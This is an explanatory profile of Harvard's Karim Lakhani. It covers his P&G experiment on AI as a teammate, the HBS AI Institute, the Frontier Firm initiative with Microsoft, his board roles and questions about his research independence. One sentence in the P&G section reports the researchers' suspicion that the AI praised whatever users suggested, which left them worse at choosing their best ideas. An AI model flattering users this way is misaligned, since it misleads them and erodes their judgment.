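The table shows quality and mood relative to people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores were spread. The last column is the share of proposals that ranked in the top tenth of all submissions.

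| Way of working | Proposals | Gain in quality | Gain in positive mood | In the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 154 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 15.0% |

A gain of 0.37 means a score about 9.6% higher. On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, which is the result the paper's title refers to. This comparison is imprecise, because the published margins of error are consistent with anything from an advantage of about 0.1 for pairs without AI to one of about 0.35 for individuals with AI.

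Giving AI to a pair added only about 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. From these figures, the authors suggest that roughly 60% of AI's benefit to people working alone came from it doing some of what a colleague would have done. They offer this estimate only as a guide, which is sensible because it depends on the uncertain 0.15.

P&G cared most about exceptional proposals, and employees working alone with AI were not clearly more likely to produce them than those working alone without it. Pairs with AI were about two and a half times as likely as individuals without AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth, but their lead over pairs without AI could also have been due to chance. A company that halved its teams because of the average results could lose some of its best ideas.

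AI changed the kinds of ideas people proposed, too. Researchers working alone without it leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards marketing ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. AI also helped people who rarely developed products. Working alone with it, they did about as well as pairs that included someone with more experience. This resembles broadcast search, except that the outside knowledge came from a model.

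The proposals written with AI were also longer, at nearly 900 words compared with about 380 for people working alone without it. Many people took more than three-quarters of their text from the AI almost word for word. The main doubt about the study is therefore whether the judges rewarded better ideas or fuller and smoother writing.

The paper reports that judges did not favour longer proposals among those written without AI, and that correcting for typing errors made little difference. It also reports that AI had already improved the five initial ideas before anyone wrote a full proposal. These checks help but don't settle the matter, because proposals written without AI were mostly short, so they are weak evidence of how judges respond to 900 polished words, and people had also used AI to write the initial ideas. Judges also saw no gain in the proposals' feasibility. The best test would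 be which ideas became successful products, but the experiment did not track that.

People who used AI seem to have been worse at choosing among their own ideas. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for those who used AI. The researchers suspect that the model praised whatever people suggested, whereas a colleague would have objected. The AI users' ideas were good enough on average that the one they chose was still better than the one chosen without AI. They were also less confident, and were 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect a place in the top tenth.

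The improvement in mood is weaker evidence of companionship than the word "teammate" suggests. People rated their own enthusiasm and anxiety on a single day, when many were trying a new tool as part of a training programme. Anything new and interesting might have had a similar effect. Most of the pairs had never worked together before, and they met only online, so the comparison left out whatever people gain from knowing a colleague for years.

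These findings all come from one company, P&G, which gave money to Lakhani's institute during the study. P&G had also paid Lakhani as a consultant in 2021 and 2022. The authors disclose both facts and state that they kept full independence. They registered their main questions and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick convenient results, although the questions about mood and exceptional proposals were more exploratory.

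The researchers advise readers to rely on the direction of the effects, not their sizes, because models change so quickly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far weaker than the models of late 2026, and most participants had little practice with AI, so the averages may understate what the same staff could do now. It is harder to guess whether the problem with choosing ideas has become better or worse, since that depends on people's habits as well as the model.

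According to a note in the paper, proposals made with AI were more similar in meaning, though their quality varied as much as before. This matters for Lakhani's older work on crowds and contests. *The Crowdless Future?*, an earlier study by Lakhani, Léonard Boussioux and others, had found that people working with AI could outperform a human crowd at creative problem solving. But if a company replaced a crowd with hundreds of employees consulting the same model, each extra proposal would be more likely to repeat an earlier one, and would raise the expected quality of the best proposal less than an independent entry in one of his contests would.

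## What is his role now, and how close is his work to the companies he studies?

Lakhani is still the Dorothy and Michael Hintze Professor of Business Administration at Harvard Business School. A Harvard page online in June 2026 also lists him as founder and co-director of LISH and principal investigator of the NASA Tournament Lab. He developed Data Science and AI for Leaders, a required course for the school's MBA students, according to *Dr. Karim R. Lakhani*, a profile on the website of NACD, an American association of company directors. In May 2026 he and Jackie Lane were hosting a LISH seminar series on how AI is changing business and society.

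It is less clear whether he still chairs the institute that he founded with Vladimir Jacimovic, an executive fellow at the school. He was probably still chair in the spring of 2026. A company filing of 29 April 2026 lists him as chair since February 2022, and a Harvard press release, revised after the renaming, calls him chair of the HBS AI Institute. A Harvard biography online in July 2026 also calls him chair, but it uses the institute's old name and may be out of date. In April 2026 the team page, HBS AI Institute's *People*, gave his title as "Founding Chair" of D^3. That might suggest he had handed the job to someone else, but Microsoft had already used the title for him in November 2025, before the filing that lists him as chair. None of these sources shows who holds the post in December.

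### A new name and a managing director

D^3 became the HBS AI Institute in April 2026, so its name now refers to the business school instead of Harvard as a whole. Harvard advertised for a managing director on 27 April, according to a copy of the advert on the job site Academic Jobs (2026), and the job description also emphasises ties to the school.

Harvard University's job advertisement, *Managing Director, HBS AI Institute*, describes the institute's "next phase" as a move from launch and early growth to long-term integration. The managing director would be the institute's administrative head, in charge of staff, budgets and planning. They would also manage partnerships with companies and policymakers, and work with the faculty leaders on strategy. Candidates needed at least ten years of leadership experience but no deep technical expertise. The school apparently wanted an administrator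 to run an established organisation while professors continued to lead the research. The advertisement does not name those professors, and the vacancy has since closed.

### The Frontier Firm AI Initiative

The institute's largest recent project with companies is the Frontier Firm AI Initiative, which it launched with Microsoft on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, the HBS AI Institute (2025) defines Frontier Firms as "human led, agent operated" organisations that put AI at the core of their strategy. Agents are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

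The HBS AI Institute uses the term "Frontier Firm" on the initiative's web page for anything from a one-person start-up to a large enterprise. It also describes Frontier Firms as companies that choose to take part in rigorous research. That differs from running on agents, since a company can run on agents without joining a study, or join one while its agents do very little. To learn whether Frontier Firms perform better, researchers would have to measure how much work the agents do.

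The first cohort has 14 members. The table gives some of what Microsoft reported about them in *Meet the inaugural class of the Frontier Firm AI Initiative*. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant.

| Organisation | Business | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Banking | Nearly 100,000 employees use Copilot |
| BNY | Banking | 150 "digital employees" report to human managers |
| Cigna Healthcare | Health insurance | Two-thirds of eligible members use its virtual assistant |
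| Clifford Chance | Law | 90% of employees actively use Copilot |
| DuPont | Industrial materials | AI predicts when equipment needs maintenance |
| Eaton | Power equipment | Product design takes over 40% less time |
| Eli Lilly | Medicines | More than 40,000 people use Copilot |
| EY | Professional services | More than 150,000 employees have Copilot |
| GHD | Engineering | 5,000 people have Copilot, and over 90% actively use it |
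| Kantar | Market research | All 20,000 employees have Copilot |
| Levi Strauss | Clothing | Staff build and use agents across the business |
| Lumen | Telecommunications | Engineering projects take 20–30% less time |
| Mastercard | Payments | More than 18,000 employees use Copilot |
| Nestlé | Food | Nearly 100,000 employees use AI tools, including Copilot |

Most of these figures measure how many people use AI, not what they gain from it. The Eaton and Lumen figures do measure results, but Microsoft gives no comparison with similar teams that lacked the tools, so other changes at the companies could explain part of the gain. Lumen's chief revenue officer, Ashley Haynes-Gaspar, advises companies to run a controlled trial for each use of agents and to stop what doesn't work.

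The initiative is meant to run experiments of that kind. Lakhani's colleagues on it are Iavor Bojinov, Raffaella Sadun, Rem Koning, Shunyuan Zhang and Kadeem Noray, all of the business school. They announced five areas of research:

- how people and AI can work together in a company's core functions
- how to manage AI agents, a theory they call "agent boss"
- how to build workflows out of agents
- a "radar" for Frontier Firms that draws on start-ups built around AI
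- how new technologies change firms' demand for skills and labour

The experiments were to start in sales, IT and finance. Clifford Chance is working with the initiative to measure Copilot's effect on productivity, and Lumen is building agents to handle customer renewals and help train new sales engineers.

The institute's pages on the initiative do not yet report results from these experiments, but they preview a case by Bojinov, Sadun and Zhang, who advise companies not to assume that employees will discover uses for AI by themselves. They recommend that frontline staff first experiment in a structured way, after which the company can adapt and scale up what they learn. The case sorts employees by skill and willingness, and gives special attention to skilled sceptics because their colleagues trust them and may follow if they change their minds. Bojinov, Sadun and Zhang also expect agents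 to be harder to introduce than ordinary AI tools, because someone has to write down what experienced staff know but have never recorded. The advice is plausible, but the preview includes no data on whether companies that follow it do better.

HBS AI Institute's *80 Apps in One Afternoon* also describes an event for the initiative's members on 11 March 2026. About 100 executives attended, and in a session led by Koning they built more than 80 working applications by describing what they wanted in ordinary language. One application read an executive's e-mail, calendar and documents each morning and picked out the decisions that needed attention. According to the institute, the best applications came from people who knew their business problem well, not from those who were confident with technology. But it gives no measure of quality and does not say how many of the applications people went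 on to use. The session shows that executives can now make a prototype in an afternoon, but it does not show whether their companies benefit.

### What he tells executives

Lakhani's public advice is mostly about the companies using AI. When D^3 announced its first corporate partners in 2024, he said AI was "only half of the answer". He later co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article *A Guide to Building Change Resilience in the Age of AI*. The HBS AI Institute, summarising the article in *Insights*, presents the problem as a gap between what AI could do for organisations and how little of it they have put into practice. "Change resilience" is, roughly, an organisation's ability to keep adapting as the technology changes.

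At the launch of the Frontier Firm initiative, he warned that executives who commit fully to AI "without a clear path forward" risk one fruitless pilot after another. He had earlier advised companies in the HBS AI Institute's *AI Won't Replace Humans*, whose full title continues with the prediction that "humans with AI will replace humans without AI". He recommended that they experiment, set up safe places to try out tools, run internal training camps and develop uses of AI for all employees, not only technical staff.

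Lakhani has said that the point of AI is to augment people's abilities, not to replace them, and that its effects on jobs depend on how people choose to use it. This is partly a hope about what companies will do. A company whose employees all work with AI may still need fewer of them. At P&G, one person with AI could match a pair without it, and a manager who read that could use the result to improve proposals or to cut staff. The initiative's research on the demand for labour could help show which use companies choose.

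He has also treated the effect on expertise as an open question. The abstract for his talk at Harvard's engineering school, *Generative AI and the Transformation of Expertise*, raises the questions of what new skills workers will need and how institutions should support expertise that combines people and AI. The risks he discusses in these statements are mainly to companies and workers, and the statements do not amount to a position on the safety of more advanced AI.

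### Boards and other outside work

Lakhani also advises and helps govern organisations outside Harvard. The last column gives the latest evidence for each role.

| Organisation | Role | Since | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Director | March 2025 | Listed in April 2026 |
| VideaHealth, a dental AI company | Director | Not stated | Listed in October 2025 |
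| Flagship Pioneering, which creates biotechnology companies | Part-time academic partner | 2021 | Listed in October 2025 |
| Aspire Institute, an educational charity | Co-founder and faculty director | Idea dates from 2017 | Listed on an undated staff page |
| Mozilla Corporation, maker of the Firefox browser | Director | February 2016 | Missing from 2025 biographies |

Cloudflare paid him $422,854 for 2025, according to its *Form 10-K/A* (2026). Of this, $22,917 was cash and the rest was a grant of shares that he receives in three yearly parts. At the end of March 2026 he held 4,457 shares, far below 1% of the company. His term as a director was due to end at the 2026 annual meeting, where he was up for re-election to a term ending in 2029. The filing predates the vote, so it doesn't show whether he is still a director.

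According to Flagship, he works with its founder, Noubar Afeyan, on strategy for digital technology and machine learning, and advises on hiring. The two have also taught a Harvard course on commercialising science. Aspire supports students around the world who are the first in their families to attend college. According to Aspire Institute (2026), he founded it with Tarun Khanna, a colleague at the business school, after they noticed a group of international students visiting the campus.

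The start date for Mozilla comes from The Org, a directory of company staff. It still lists him on Mozilla's board, but its dates are unreliable. For example, it dates his current professorship to 2006, when he was an assistant professor. An older biography, CXOTalk's *Karim Lakhani, Harvard Business School*, also lists Mozilla. By 2025 his biographies named Cloudflare and VideaHealth instead, so he had probably left Mozilla's board. None of them mentions the carmaker Local Motors, whose board he also once sat on.

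### Can he study his partners independently?

Research like Lakhani's is hard to do without help from companies. Only a consulting firm can let researchers test a new tool on hundreds of its consultants, and P&G's staff worked on real P&G problems. Working with companies makes the results more useful than those of a laboratory exercise with students, but a company can decline a study it doesn't like, and it has an interest in how the results look.

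In 2024, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard announced its partnerships with JPMorgan Chase and BCG. In the announcement, it described its team as unbiased and said that Harvard faculty rigorously review all its research, but it also promised to focus on "furthering the firms' aggressive AI strategies". That promise can conflict with unbiased research, because helping a firm succeed with AI assumes that the firm should use it, and researchers have to be free to find otherwise.

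The BCG and P&G experiments both used random assignment and blind grading to protect against a convenient answer. As further protection, the P&G experiment was registered in advance and P&G's payments were fully disclosed. Both experiments also produced some results that were unwelcome to anyone promoting AI. Nothing in the published studies or disclosures indicates that a partner changed or suppressed a finding.

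These protections apply after researchers have chosen a question, a company and a set of tasks, and do much less to protect the choice itself. Most of the Frontier Firm initiative's research areas are about how to make AI work well inside a company, and its members had already decided to invest in AI. A firm that tried AI agents and gave up would be a useful comparison, but it has little reason to join. Lakhani faced a similar problem with InnoCentive, where people who had no solution to offer never appeared in the data.

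Microsoft sells AI, whereas P&G mainly uses it and could waste money because of an exaggerated result. Microsoft also takes part in the experiments, and it reports that at least 11 of the 14 organisations have given staff Microsoft Copilot. Neither Microsoft nor Harvard explains in its announcement who pays for the research, who controls the data or whether companies can review findings before publication. The eventual papers could include these details, and registering the experiments in advance would make it harder to leave out disappointing results.

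Individual gifts are harder to assess. The HBS AI Institute's *Leadership Donors* page lists Philip and Mary Erdoes among its donors. Mary Erdoes runs JPMorgan's asset and wealth management business and spoke for the bank when it became a partner. The page gives no amounts or conditions, and a personal gift from a graduate of the school is not evidence that the bank influenced any research.

Lakhani's finances matter most where his research overlaps with a company that pays him. Cloudflare's board classes him as an independent director, which under stock-exchange rules means he has no material relationship with the company apart from his seat. That classification has no bearing on his independence as a researcher. Cloudflare is not in the Frontier Firm cohort, but its investor day in June 2026 was about leading the "agentic internet era", according to Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Proxy filing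 summary*, so it stands to gain if companies adopt agents quickly. His future papers on agents should disclose the board seat and the shares.
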